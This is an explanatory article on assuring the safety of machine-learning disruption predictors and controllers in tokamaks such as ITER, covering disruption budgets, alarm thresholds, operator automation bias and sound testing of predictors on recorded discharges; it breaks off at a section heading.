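# Safety and reliability assurance for machine-learning controllers in fusion reactors and other critical energy infrastructure

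## What does machine learning do in an energy plant, and what can go wrong?

A machine-learning controller is a program that engineers fit to recorded data or train in a simulator, then connect to physical equipment. It derives its rules from that training instead of having engineers write them one by one. In fusion experiments, such programs forecast dangerous states of the fuel and set heating and magnet commands many times a second, and one has adjusted the power of a research fission reactor. Safety and reliability assurance means determining how far people can trust such a program with a given job, and arranging the plant so that its mistakes have tolerable consequences.

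Most of the experimental evidence comes from one type of fusion machine, the tokamak. Tokamaks fail often and quickly, and the laboratories that run them have decades of records of these failures.

### How a tokamak works and how it fails

A tokamak is a ring-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons have come loose from the nuclei. At more than 100 million kelvin, nuclei of deuterium and tritium (two heavy forms of hydrogen) fuse and release energy. Coils around the ring supply part of the magnetic field, and a current through the plasma, often millions of amperes, supplies the rest. The combined field spirals around the ring and keeps the plasma off the walls. Present machines run in pulses, called discharges or shots. ITER, the largest tokamak, is under construction in southern France. According to *Configurable real-time emergency pulse termination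 system for investment protection* (Karkinsky, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), it will be capable of a plasma current of 15 million amperes, with more than 350 megajoules of heat in the plasma.

The current is also the weak point. In a disruption, an instability breaks up the field, and the plasma loses first its heat and then its current, releasing the energy of both into the surrounding structure. In *Disruption prediction with artificial intelligence techniques in tokamak plasmas*, Vega, Murari and colleagues (2022) report that the loss of heat, called the thermal quench, takes about a millisecond. The current quench follows at once and lasts from a few to hundreds of milliseconds in today's machines. They warn that in ITER the heat could be more than ten times the melting threshold of the most resistant materials, and the forces could exceed the weight of an Airbus A380.

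Those forces come from electric currents in the metal structures around the plasma. A collapsing plasma current induces eddy currents in them, and a plasma that drifts into the wall sends part of its own current through the vessel as a halo current. Both kinds of current push on the structure as they cross the magnetic field. A fast current quench makes the eddy currents worse, and a slow one gives halo currents longer to act, so engineers want a duration in between. *Aligning Thermal and Current Quenches with a High Density Low-Z Injection* (2025) gives a range of 50 to 150 milliseconds for ITER.

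A disruption can also create a dangerous beam of runaway electrons. The cooled plasma resists the current, the current falls, and the changing magnetic field induces a strong electric field. Some electrons then gain energy faster than they lose it in collisions, approach the speed of light, and knock other electrons into the same state. *Modelling of shattered pellet injection experiments on the ASDEX Upgrade tokamak* (2023) gives up to 10 million amperes and 20 megajoules for such a beam in ITER. That is roughly the energy in half a litre of petrol, and the beam can deposit it on a small patch of wall. Eidietis (2021), in *Prospects for Disruption Handling in a Commercial Tokamak Fusion Reactor*, calls runaways the most intractable problem in softening a disruption.

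A disruption can start when the plasma is too dense or carries too much pressure or current for its magnetic field, when it moves up or down out of position, when a power supply fails, or when an operator makes a mistake. The time left before the disruption depends on the cause. Designers stretch the plasma's cross-section vertically to improve performance, but this makes its vertical position unstable, so magnets must correct it continuously. On DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, controllers have held plasmas whose vertical drift would have grown almost threefold every 1.25 milliseconds without control. Impurity atoms from the wall act more slowly. They collect in the core and radiate its heat away, typically over hundreds of milliseconds.

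Disruptions with slow causes give earlier signs, but an early sign is weak evidence that a disruption will follow. *Towards Transparent and Accurate Plasma State Monitoring at JET* (2025) plotted expert-labelled events from JET, a large British tokamak that has since closed, on a model's learned map of plasma states. Impurity influxes mostly fell in the map's stable region, while the later accumulation of impurities in the core fell in the transitional and disruptive regions. Not every influx leads to accumulation, so a controller that reacted to every influx would often act unnecessarily.

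Disruption rates vary widely with the scenario and the operators' skill. Vega and colleagues report that the rate on JET reached 80% in the baseline scenario meant for ITER. On DIII-D, experience and better control cut the rate in one family of discharges from about 10–15% to under 2% between 1997 and 2009, according to Humphreys, Ambrosino and colleagues (2020) in *Design of the ITER Plasma Control System for Disruption Prevention and Mitigation*. They interpret disruptions as a problem of control and operations, which is why a better controller seems worth having.

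### The control loop and the layers around it

The plasma control system is the set of real-time computers that runs a discharge. It works in a loop. Diagnostics measure magnetic fields, temperature, density and radiation. Software uses those readings to estimate the plasma's state, such as its shape and position, which no instrument observes directly. A controller compares the estimate with the target and computes a correction, which actuators (magnet coils, heating beams, microwave sources, gas valves) carry out. In the ITER design that Humphreys and colleagues describe, a supervisor oversees the loop and monitors for events that call for a different method of control. When it detects one, it determines whether the event matters in the present context, ranks it against other events and selects a response.

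Eidietis orders the responses roughly from mildest to most drastic: keep away from unstable conditions, suppress an instability that has begun to grow, ramp the current down early, and, if all of that fails, fire the mitigation system. The first three steps are avoidance. Mitigation is used when the plasma cannot be saved, and is meant to limit the damage. ITER's system shoots shattered pellets of frozen material into the plasma so that the heat radiates away evenly. A "rapid" ramp-down at ITER takes about 60 seconds, while the pellets need some 30 milliseconds to arrive.

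Mitigation also involves a compromise, even when the alarm is perfectly timed. The injected material has to spread the heat, keep the current quench within its allowed range and prevent runaway electrons, and each of these aims calls for a different quantity and kind of material.

Other layers of protection operate independently of the control system. Karkinsky and colleagues divide ITER's controls according to what is at stake. The plasma control system runs normal operation, an interlock system protects the machine (which engineers call investment protection), and a central safety system handles nuclear and personal protection. ITER describes the interlock and safety systems as fully independent of the central control system.

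One interlock function shows how the plasma control system and the interlock divide the work of handling a fault. Cutting off a pulse instantly puts heavy mechanical and thermal loads on the machine, so Karkinsky and colleagues have built a prototype that counts down instead. A fault in the plant sends a stop code, a stored table assigns that code a deadline, and the control system has until then to bring the stored energy down in an orderly way. A later fault can shorten the deadline, but nothing can lengthen it. If the counter runs out, the interlock acts, whatever the control system is doing. The simple countdown logic runs in dedicated hardware with a duplicate, and the team is developing it under an international standard for safety-related electronics.

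### Where learning comes in

Physicists use machine learning in fusion reactors because they cannot calculate plasma behavior quickly from theory. Detailed plasma simulations can take days or months, according to SciTechDaily's *Princeton AI Tames Fusion Plasma Hotter Than the Sun*. The learned models in PACMAN, a control framework from Princeton, complete a full cycle in about 20 milliseconds, whereas a human operator who is concentrating needs seconds.

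**Training data** are the recorded examples a model learns from. *A Review of Machine Learning Applications to Disruptions* (Rea, Benjamin and colleagues, 2023) lists 13,000 discharges from DIII-D, 19,000 from the Chinese tokamak EAST and 5,500 from Alcator C-Mod in Massachusetts. ITER cannot build up a comparable record of its own disruptions, because each one could damage it.

A **classifier** sorts inputs into categories. Most disruption predictors are classifiers. They estimate the risk of an impending disruption from live measurements, and an alarm policy, often a simple threshold, turns the estimate into an alarm. *AI & ML in Fusion* (Rea, 2023) scores these predictors by two rates, the share of real disruptions they catch and the share of healthy discharges they wrongly flag.

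**Reinforcement learning** produces a controller by trial and error. The program acts in a simulated tokamak, where a scoring rule rewards good results, and over many attempts it settles on a way of acting that scores well. The program learns the simulator's physics, including any errors in it.

**Distribution shift** is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Vega and colleagues report that conventional predictors quickly get worse on discharges unlike their training examples. Experimental programmes produce such discharges all the time because their purpose is to try new conditions.

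### Four jobs for a model

How much an error costs depends on the job, and above all on what stands between a wrong output and the hardware.

The least risky use of machine learning is to advise operators. A model gives them a risk estimate or a map of the plasma's state, and they decide how to respond, often between discharges. A wrong estimate can lead them to plan the next discharge badly, but a person has to act on it before it affects the plant, and that person can also see other instruments.

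A model that triggers protection has to act without that person, because nobody can react within tens of milliseconds. Rea and colleagues report that on DIII-D, a predictor built from many decision trees delivers its risk estimate in under 200 microseconds, and a fast shutdown starts when the estimate crosses a preset threshold. The model's only available action is to trigger that shutdown. If it misses a disruption, the machine takes the full load. If it raises a false alarm, it ends a healthy discharge, and the emergency termination itself can do damage. In the 2020 ITER scheme of Humphreys and colleagues, which they described as still in flux, an advanced protection system sends the request to fire the pellets through the central interlocks. A learned predictor in that position would be part of the system that protects the plant from its controllers, rather than one of those controllers.

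A model that chooses set points influences the whole discharge, because conventional controllers steer the plasma towards the targets it picks, such as a shape or a pressure. Eidietis describes a neural network on DIII-D that estimates how fast a vertical drift would grow. The control system makes the plasma less elongated when that estimate, with its uncertainty, nears the limit of what the magnets can handle. If the network underestimates this rate, the plasma can drift towards the limit while every conventional loop works correctly and no component reports a fault. Humphreys and colleagues argue that a predictor for this use must identify the specific instability and give a continuous measure of how close it is. A controller cannot determine which way to steer from a general disruption warning.

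In the last job, the model commands the actuators itself. Next Step Fusion, a Luxembourg company, trained a controller by reinforcement learning and ran it on DIII-D, where it converted raw magnetic readings directly into coil commands, according to its founder in NS Energy's *AI Brings Smarter Control to Fusion*. A mistake in such a controller reaches the coils on the next cycle. Engineers have no separate state estimate to check, and unless they add a limiter, the interlocks are the only remaining protection.

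This order ranks exposure, but the size of the loss also depends on the machine. A missed alarm on ITER could do far more damage than a bad coil command on a small experiment. Eidietis judges that a research tokamak can accept disruptions, while ITER can accept an early ramp-down but not a disruption. A commercial reactor would have to run for 18 months or more at a stretch, so it could not routinely accept either.

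### Harm to people and damage to the machine

A melted wall or a bent vessel is expensive and can stop a plant for a long time without hurting anyone. Engineers therefore reserve the term "safety function" for functions whose failure could harm people or the environment, and they hold these to stricter rules than equipment protection.

Fusion starts with a safety advantage. A fusion plasma cannot run away like a chain reaction, because it needs constant fuelling and tight control to burn. "If you cannot control the reaction, the machine switches itself off," the physicist Sehila González de Vicente of the International Atomic Energy Agency told Willis and Liou in *Safety in Fusion*. In a proposed rule, *Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission says that the structures of near-term machines should not need active cooling after shutdown to keep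 radioactive material contained. The commission expects credible accidents to give a person off site a low dose, for example under 10 millisieverts.

The remaining hazards are mainly tritium, which is radioactive, and material that neutrons from the plasma have made radioactive, including dust inside the vessel. The plasma holds little of the tritium. ITER's *Safety and the environment* puts the fuel in the reactor at less than four grams at any moment, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives a maximum tritium inventory of 4,000 grams for ITER, so a plasma controller acts on about a thousandth of that inventory.

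The two kinds of harm overlap at the vacuum vessel, which takes the forces of a disruption and is also the first barrier that confines the tritium. ITER's *Nuclear safety* describes how engineers adapted design codes for fission reactor vessels to cover, among other things, the stresses of vertical displacement. If the vessel is strong enough for those loads, keeping people safe does not depend on a predictor being right. If a designer relied on the predictor to justify a lighter vessel, the predictor would have a safety function.

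This separation is harder to make in a fission plant. A fission core contains more than a hundred tonnes of fuel, and operators must be able to actively stop the chain reaction. Afterwards, the fuel still produces enough heat to need engineered emergency cooling. A fission plant must have a second cooling loop that can take over from the first, whereas ITER does not class its cooling water system as a safety function. A model that misjudges cooling could therefore ruin components in a tokamak, but at a fission plant it could endanger the public.

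Failures in a power grid can spread. When an overloaded line disconnects, its power shifts immediately to neighbouring lines, which may overload and disconnect in turn. A wrong command from a controller can therefore cut off a hospital in another region, even if it does no harm to the equipment being controlled.

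## How reliable must a warning be, for automatic protection and for a human operator?

A disruption predictor is reliable enough when the machine can withstand the disruptions the predictor misses and the laboratory can tolerate losing the discharges stopped by false alarms. Both limits depend on the plant, so the requirement for ITER differs from that for a small experiment or a power station.

### ITER's disruption budget

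ITER's operating plan will include a disruption budget, which tracks the cumulative effect of all disruptions on the machine. In *Progress in Disruption Prevention for ITER*, Strait, Barr and colleagues (2019) say that an unmitigated disruption above 8.4 million amperes may be so severe that ITER could tolerate only one or two in its lifetime. As the current approaches 15 million amperes, they expect the tolerance to fall to the order of one unmitigated disruption in 10,000 discharges. They also reproduce one possible path to that point, which allows more disruptions early on, at reduced current. By full fusion power, it allows only 1% of discharges to disrupt and requires the mitigation system to deal with 95–99% of those.

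These numbers are consistent only at the top of the range. If 1% of discharges disrupt and mitigation fails in 5% of those, ITER would have five unmitigated disruptions in 10,000 discharges. Mitigation must succeed in 99% of disruptions to reduce that to one.

The assumed 1% disruption rate is also demanding. Earlier design work for ITER's mitigation system assumed about one disruption per 20 discharges. JET disrupted in roughly 3–4% of routine discharges, according to a survey that *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026) cites, and far more often in the scenario meant for ITER. At one disruption per 20 discharges, mitigation would have to work in 99.8% of disruptions to meet the same target. Better prevention therefore lowers the reliability required of the predictor that fires the pellets.

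Under ITER's revised baseline of 2024, the wall facing the plasma will be tungsten instead of beryllium, and the first experiments will use wall panels that absorb heat in their own mass rather than being cooled by water. *The 2024 New Baseline ITER Research Plan* (Yoon, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) sets no new numerical rate, but it requires the number of unmitigated disruptions to be "very low" from the start of the later deuterium-tritium phase, when water will cool all the components inside the vessel.

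In the first phase, by contrast, the team wants some unmitigated disruptions so that it can measure the loads. It expects no tungsten to melt in the early scenarios, which run at up to 7.5 million amperes and half the full magnetic field. At 15 million amperes, simulations predict melting only in small areas of the wall while the current collapses, although the forces on the vessel may stop the tests sooner. A missed alarm at this stage could damage a patch of tungsten, while one a few years later could damage a water-cooled component.

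ITER's first phase cannot reproduce all the conditions of later operation. Its plasmas will hold about 60 megajoules of heat at full current, compared with 350 in a full-power deuterium-tritium plasma. They will also lack two sources of runaway electrons: tritium decay and gamma rays from activated structures. The plan in *ITER Project Status* (Loarte, 2024) is therefore to retune the mitigation system at every step up in current.

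Loarte's slides also help to put "one in 10,000" into proportion. The first deuterium-tritium phase has a limited allowance of neutrons, enough for about 580 discharges that burn at 500 megawatts for 300 seconds. At a 1% disruption rate, about six of those would disrupt. If mitigation fails in 5% of disruptions, ITER has roughly a 25% chance of at least one unmitigated disruption among the 580. If it fails in 1%, the chance is about 6%. (Both figures assume that disruptions are independent, which is generous, since one badly understood scenario can produce several.)

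A power plant that survives every disruption could still fail commercially, so cost may limit the acceptable disruption rate more tightly than damage does. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* cites an economic analysis by Maris and colleagues, who found that even moderate disruption rates raise the cost of electricity enough to threaten fusion's commercial viability.

### How much warning each response needs

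An alarm is useful only if the response can finish in time, and the responses differ by a factor of thousands.

| Response at ITER | Warning needed | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Push the plasma upwards with coils inside the vessel | At least about 10 milliseconds before the current quench | That a disruption is coming |
| Fire shattered pellets | About 30 milliseconds before the thermal quench | That a disruption is coming |
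| Correct the plasma and carry on | Long enough for the actuators to change its course | Which instability, and how close it is |
| Ramp the current down quickly | About 60 seconds | That the plasma will stay stable on the way down |

The new baseline includes the coil response. A disrupting plasma that moves down hits the divertor, the exhaust structure at the bottom of the vessel, which is water-cooled from the start. Yoon and colleagues plan to use the coils to make upward movement more likely, so that the uncooled wall panels take the load instead.

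Strait and colleagues say that a trigger for mitigation with pellets may need as little as 30 milliseconds of warning and only a yes-or-no signal. A warning meant to save the discharge has to come earlier and carry more detail.

Writers on disruption prediction sometimes confuse the warning time needed for mitigation with the time needed for avoidance. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* puts the warning needed to end a plasma gracefully at 50–100 milliseconds. That would be enough to use ITER's mitigation pellets, but an orderly ramp-down at ITER takes about a thousand times as long. A predictor that gives an average warning of 100 milliseconds can therefore be excellent for triggering mitigation but almost useless for avoidance.

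The event used to measure warning time also matters. JET's routine detection system used magnetic activity and peaks in radiation, which come before the heat is lost, but also jumps in current and voltage, which come afterwards and mark the start of the current quench. An alarm from the later signals might still help against the forces of the current quench, but it comes too late to help with the heat. If every alarm before the current quench counts as a success, these late alarms score the same as those raised before the heat is lost.

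Even a correct alarm may not show how soon a disruption will come. Warning times on JET ranged from a few milliseconds to the order of a second. Physicists there tried to narrow this range by combining three predictors, one each for avoidance, orderly termination and mitigation. Across more than 1,000 discharges, the predictors' warning times hardly overlapped. The avoidance predictor gave at least 400 milliseconds of warning, and the mitigation predictor gave tens of milliseconds. The control system could therefore use which predictor had fired to set a lower bound on the time left.

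The time a response needs can change even when the predictor stays the same. A tearing mode is an instability in which the magnetic field breaks and reconnects into islands. The islands normally rotate with the plasma, but they can slow and lock in place, which often leads to a disruption. ITER can shrink them by aiming microwave beams at them. Strait and colleagues report that the blanket modules lining ITER's vessel could make an island lock significantly sooner than earlier estimates, which considered only the vessel wall. That leaves less time to re-aim the beams after detection and makes a stronger case for keeping them aimed at the vulnerable layer throughout. Extrapolation from existing machines suggests that ITER may have hundreds of milliseconds or even seconds between an island locking and the disruption. The uncertainty is large, but such a delay would be ample for the pellets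 and too short for a 60-second ramp-down.

### When disruptions are rare, many alarms are false

To judge how far to believe an alarm, an operator needs to know the predictor's precision, which is the share of its alarms that are real. Precision depends on the predictor's recall (the share of real disruptions it catches in time), its false-alarm rate, and how often the machine disrupts.

Take 10,000 discharges, of which 100 would disrupt, and a predictor with 95% recall that raises false alarms in 1% of healthy discharges. It catches 95 disruptions and misses 5. It also stops 99 of the 9,900 healthy discharges. Of its 194 alarms, 95 are real, a precision of 49%. In general, with disruption rate p, recall r and false-alarm rate f:

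precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

The table applies this to other machines, with the false-alarm rate fixed at 1%.

| Disruption rate | Recall | Real alarms | False alarms | Misses | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (JET, baseline scenario) | 95% | 7,600 | 20 | 400 | 99.7% |
| 5% (older ITER assumption) | 95% | 475 | 95 | 25 | 83% |
| 1% (ITER at full power) | 95% | 95 | 99 | 5 | 49% |
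| 1% (ITER at full power) | 99% | 99 | 99 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.1% (a very stable plant) | 95% | 9.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 9% |

A predictor's precision falls as disruptions become rarer. With the same predictor, nearly every alarm would be real in the JET scenario, but ten out of eleven would be false on a plant that seldom disrupts. Precision measured on a disruption-prone machine therefore overstates the precision a laboratory can expect when it moves the model to a stable one.

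The five misses, not the predictor's precision, put ITER over its limit on unmitigated disruptions. Raising recall to 99% would reduce the misses to one, but ITER would then have only one unmitigated disruption if the pellets never failed. If the predictor catches 99% of disruptions and the injectors work 99% of the time, 98% of disruptions are mitigated, and ITER suffers two unmitigated disruptions in 10,000 discharges instead of one. An alarm that arrives 10 milliseconds before a disruption also counts as a miss, because it is too late for the pellets. Even with an average of one unmitigated disruption, the chance of two or more is roughly one in four.

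False-alarm rates per discharge also don't account for how long a discharge lasts, so designers of long-pulse machines need a rate per hour. Suppose a predictor wrongly stops 1% of healthy five-second discharges. If it keeps raising false alarms at the same rate per second, it will stop about 45% of healthy 300-second discharges. In practice, false alarms cluster in particular phases, such as the ramp-up, so the true figure may be lower.

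False alarms would be a bigger problem for a power plant than for ITER. A false-alarm rate of 1% per 300 seconds, which would be good for ITER, amounts to about three unnecessary shutdowns a day in continuous operation, or nearly 1,600 over an 18-month run. To have only one in that time, the plant would need a predictor with a false-alarm rate about 1,600 times lower and no loss of recall.

### Where to set the threshold

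Lowering the alarm threshold catches more disruptions and stops more healthy discharges. The best setting depends on what each kind of error costs.

Suppose a model estimates a probability q that a disruption is coming, and that the choice is to fire the pellets now or not at all. Let M be the cost of an unmitigated disruption. Let S be the cost of firing, including the lost discharge and the load on the machine, and assume for the moment that S is the same whether or not the disruption was real. Firing then costs S for certain, and holding back costs q·M on average. Firing is cheaper when

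q > S / M

If an unmitigated disruption is as harmful as 100 shutdowns, the control system should stop the discharge when the probability of a disruption reaches 1%. This is the right choice even though most of the discharges stopped near that threshold would not have disrupted.

The costs of firing may differ between the two cases. Call the cost of firing on a healthy plasma F, and the cost that remains when the pellets meet a real disruption R. Firing is then cheaper on average when q·R + (1 − q)·F is less than q·M, which gives the threshold

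q* = F / (F + M − R)

R matters because mitigation itself puts loads on the machine. If the pellets work badly, R approaches M, the threshold approaches 1, and firing them does little good. A better injector lowers the threshold, which justifies a more sensitive alarm.

In the simpler case of the earlier example, a missed disruption is as bad as 100 shutdowns. The predictor with 95% recall raises 194 alarms and misses 5 disruptions, for a total loss equal to 694 shutdowns. If lowering its threshold raised recall to 99% but also raised false alarms from 1% to 5% of healthy discharges, it would raise 594 alarms and miss one disruption, for the same total. The laboratory should therefore accept the 396 extra lost discharges to prevent four unmitigated disruptions only if a miss is worse than 100 shutdowns.

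The formula works only if q is calibrated, meaning that about 5% of the cases the model rates at 5% end in disruption. Training can easily make q miscalibrated. For example, engineers often balance a training set so that it contains as many disruptive examples as healthy ones. If a model trained this way reports 50% on a machine where 1% of discharges disrupt, the corrected probability is about 1%. A threshold copied from one machine to another can be wrong by a similar factor.

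ITER can tolerate such an event only once or twice in its lifetime, so the second would be far more serious than the first, and averaging the harm across events is misleading. A more sensible procedure is to fix the number of misses allowed, find the threshold that meets that limit, and then check whether the laboratory can accept the resulting false alarms. Each false alarm in the first deuterium-tritium phase wastes part of the neutron allowance, and a 1% false-alarm rate would waste about six of the 580 full-power discharges. If the number is much higher, ITER needs a better predictor or a more stable plasma, because raising the threshold would lead to more misses than the limit allows.

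The control system can also wait for stronger evidence, as long as 30 milliseconds remain, and try a less disruptive action in the meantime. Strait and colleagues describe systems with two thresholds, a lower one that starts mild preventive action and a higher one that triggers mitigation. The same arithmetic supports this design. If an action causes a loss c and has a chance e of averting a loss L, it is worth taking when q exceeds c / (e·L). For a small change in heating, c is close to zero, so a weak warning can justify the change even if it works only half the time. The time remaining is seldom known, which is why the lower bound on warning time from the JET work is valuable.

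The threshold should also change as ITER's research programme progresses. In the first phase, a miss does less damage and yields data on loads, which is a reason for a higher threshold. The threshold should be lower in the water-cooled phase, when a miss does more damage.

### What a person can do

Nobody can react within 30 milliseconds, so if firing the pellets required a person to act, every alarm would count as a miss. People can still influence the outcome, but mostly before the discharge starts.

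Human operators choose how close to the limits to run, set the thresholds, and decide which automatic response each event triggers. Yoon and colleagues expect ITER to climb from 7.5 to 15 million amperes in steps of about 2.5 million, with staff retuning control and protection at each step. Each time, someone has to decide whether the evidence from the previous step is good enough. In the high-duty operation planned for ITER, operators will have up to half an hour between the start of one discharge and the next. Cancelling the next discharge is their safest intervention, because it puts no load on the machine.

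An operator can watch slow trends during a discharge. In ITER, the plasma's current distribution will take hundreds of seconds to settle. Yoon and colleagues expect this drift to trigger tearing modes in longer burns, but note that a 50-second burn may end before they appear. An operator could see the drift coming and order a ramp-down, but the ramp-down takes about a minute, so the decision must come well over a minute before the drift crosses the limit. If the drift will cross the limit in 40 seconds, the response must be automatic.

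Operators will also find it hard to learn from experience which alarms to trust, because the pellets end the discharge whether or not a disruption was coming. Staff have to study the recordings afterwards to tell a correct alarm from a false one.

That skews the feedback the staff get. Suppose that, tired of losing discharges, they raise the threshold so that false alarms fall from 99 to 50 in 10,000 discharges while recall drops from 95% to 90%. Within months they see the benefit, which is one more completed discharge in every 200. But the change also adds five unmitigated disruptions in every 10,000 discharges, or one in 2,000, and neutrons limit the first deuterium-tritium phase to 580 discharges at full power. The staff could run the whole phase, see nothing go wrong and conclude that the change was safe. The budget should therefore determine the threshold, and changing the threshold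 should require the same review as changing the hardware.

### Alarm load, reliance and lost skill

The predictor alone would hardly burden an operator. With 194 alarms in 10,000 discharges and one discharge every half hour, it would raise about one alarm in 26 hours of operation. In its alarm guide, the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British industry body, considers an average of one alarm every ten minutes acceptable in steady running, and up to ten alarms manageable in the first ten minutes after a major upset.

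Alarm floods come from the rest of the plant. One failed power supply can set off correct alarms in the magnets, the cooling, the heating and the vacuum system. Before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, according to the Health and Safety Executive, the British safety regulator. That is about 25 times the rate the guide gives as manageable. A disruption warning would be easy to miss among hundreds of other messages, so a plant needs software that ranks events and suppresses those that follow from another. In ITER's control design, the supervisor ranks the events.

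Operators may also miss a problem when a predictor gives no warning, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automatic aid indicates and stop checking other evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999) by giving students a simulated flight task with gauges to monitor, either with an aid that was usually right or with none. Students with the aid caught about 59% of the events it failed to flag, compared with 97% for students without it, although the gauges showed these events plainly.

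When a disruption is slow enough for an operator to notice, those figures imply that the operator's check can be much less effective than expected. If the predictor misses 5% of such events and an unaided person misses 3%, the two together should miss 0.15%, provided they fail independently. If the person instead misses 41% of the events the predictor misses, the two together miss about 2%, roughly 14 times as many. The human error rates come from students in a laboratory, not trained reactor operators, so the exact factor means little. But a safety argument that multiplies the two error rates needs evidence that the person and the model fail independently.

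Operators who rely on automation can also lose skills gradually. Casner and colleagues, in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even when they seldom practised them. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. This is a problem for fusion because automation leaves judgement to the tokamak operator. With about six disruptions in 580 full-power discharges, ITER's staff will get little practice on the machine itself and will need to practise in a simulator.

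### Do explanations improve the operator's decision?

Many predictors can provide some explanation of their output. Strait and colleagues show an example from EAST, where a model built from many decision trees calculates how much each input signal contributed to the estimated risk. Other methods place the plasma on a map of safe and unstable regions. Strait and colleagues want this information mainly so that the control system can choose a response. Their argument is convincing, and engineers can test it by checking whether the chosen response works.

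Explaining a warning may not help an operator make a better decision. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) tested people on three kinds of task with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The system's recommendations improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong, which would strengthen automation bias in a control room.

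These were everyday reading and reasoning tasks, whereas a tokamak operator has information about the machine that the model lacks. If an explanation shows that nearly all the predicted risk comes from one radiation detector's signal, and the operator knows that the detector has been drifting since the morning, the operator can recognize a false alarm. If the explanation only names plausible signals, it makes a wrong alarm look well founded. The explanation shows what the model used, but not whether the measurement was sound or the physics was right.

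A laboratory could use recorded discharges to test whether explanations help its own operators judge warnings. It would show them a mix of correct and incorrect warnings, some with explanations and some without, and ask whether they would run the next discharge unchanged. The useful measure is how often they reject the wrong warnings while still acting on the right ones. Asking whether they trust the system more would not be enough, because in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, explanations also led people to accept more of the bad advice.

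## How should a predictor of hazardous states be tested?

A laboratory can test a disruption predictor on recorded discharges, since the recordings show which ones disrupted and when. The predictor estimates the risk at every time step of a replayed discharge, and researchers check whether an alarm would have come early enough. Choices in this procedure that seem minor can affect the results so much that the same kind of model looks nearly perfect in one test and misses most disruptions in another.

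### Define the event and the deadline

Researchers first have to decide what counts as a disruption. In *Predicting disruptive instabilities in controlled fusion plasmas through deep learning*, Kates-Harbeck, Svyatkovskiy and Tang (2019) describe a DIII-D discharge in which their neural network raised an alarm after about 5.2 seconds. The plasma had suddenly lost heat in two minor disruptions but had kept its current, so the alarm counted as false. If the definition had required only a loss of heat, the discharge would have counted as disruptive.

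Leaving some disruptions out of a test also affects the score. *Performance Comparison of Machine Learning Disruption Predictors at JET* (2023) covers only disruptions in the steady phase of a discharge and leaves out those caused by a vertical displacement. Its scores therefore do not apply to ramp-ups, ramp-downs or losses of vertical control.

The deadline for an alarm should be set by the response that the alarm triggers. On ADITYA, a small Indian tokamak whose discharges last about 120 milliseconds, engineers want to know about a coming disruption before one stage of the power supply switches on. The model in *Interpretable statistical feature engineering for early disruption prediction* (Agarwal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses only the first 20 to 50 milliseconds of each discharge. Its best AUC was 0.87, meaning that a randomly chosen disruptive discharge had an 87% chance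 of getting a higher risk score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing would give 50%.

Accepting alarms that come only shortly before a disruption inflates a predictor's score. In *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms*, Koshizuka and Yaguchi (2026) tested their models at four deadlines. They measured how well the models ranked discharges using a stricter score, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), on which random guessing would get about 0.15 for DIII-D. One model scored 0.93 on DIII-D when alarms had to come at least 10 milliseconds ahead, 0.82 at 40 milliseconds, 0.50 at 100 and 0.32 at 300.

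### Keep discharges and campaigns apart

The test data must be new to the model. Setting aside a random sample of short time slices from the recordings does not ensure this. In *Hierarchical Multi-to-Single-Modal Knowledge Distillation for Disruption Prediction in EAST*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) train on 50-millisecond windows that start one millisecond apart near a disruption, so neighbouring windows share 49 of their 50 milliseconds. If these windows were split at random, almost every test window would have a near-copy in the training set, and a model could score well by remembering it. Chen and colleagues avoided this by assigning each discharge as a whole to either the training set or the test set.

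Whole discharges can be near-copies too, because operators often repeat one with the same settings. Researchers should therefore also test on separate campaigns, the blocks of weeks or months in which a machine runs a set programme. On Chen and colleagues' original test set, a model that used only time-series measurements caught 95.8% of disruptions and raised false alarms in 8.2% of healthy discharges. On 668 further EAST discharges, with the same threshold, it caught 78.0% and raised false alarms in 21.5%. Chance may explain part of the drop, since the original test set had only 24 disruptions. Catching 23 of them is consistent with a true recall anywhere from about 80% to 99%.

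The split can also change which model looks best. Kates-Harbeck and colleagues divided DIII-D discharges at random, and a conventional model built from decision trees outperformed their neural network, with an AUC of 0.937 against 0.922. On JET, they trained on discharges from before the laboratory replaced its carbon wall with metal and tested on later ones. There the neural network had the higher AUC, 0.952 against 0.893. The two tokamaks differ in other ways, but a laboratory that tested only with a random split might have chosen the model that coped worse with change.

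Predictors don't always score badly when tested on a later period. In the JET comparison, three models trained on early campaigns with the metal wall performed well on campaigns up to 2020, which ran at higher power and current. The model with the most false alarms caught 97% of disruptions. The comparison's whole database contained only 412 discharges, however.

### Use only past measurements

Testing a predictor on recorded data can easily give it information from later moments, which it would not have in a running plant. Databases often store smoothed signals. If each value is the average of a 20-millisecond window centred on that moment, it includes data from the following 10 milliseconds. A predictor tested at a deadline 30 milliseconds before a disruption would then have information from 20 milliseconds before it. To prevent this, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues shifted such signals to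 later times, so their network worked with slightly old data and the test was, if anything, too hard.

Filling gaps between measurements can cause the same problem, because interpolating between two readings uses the later one before it would be available. Koshizuka and Yaguchi instead carried the last known value forward. The EAST database stores readings 100 milliseconds apart, so their models sometimes relied on values that were older than the required warning time.

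Training labels, unlike a predictor's inputs, can be based on data recorded later in the discharge. The JET researchers marked the start of the warning signs in each disruptive discharge with an algorithm that could not run as a predictor because it uses the complete recording.

### Fix the alarm policy before the test

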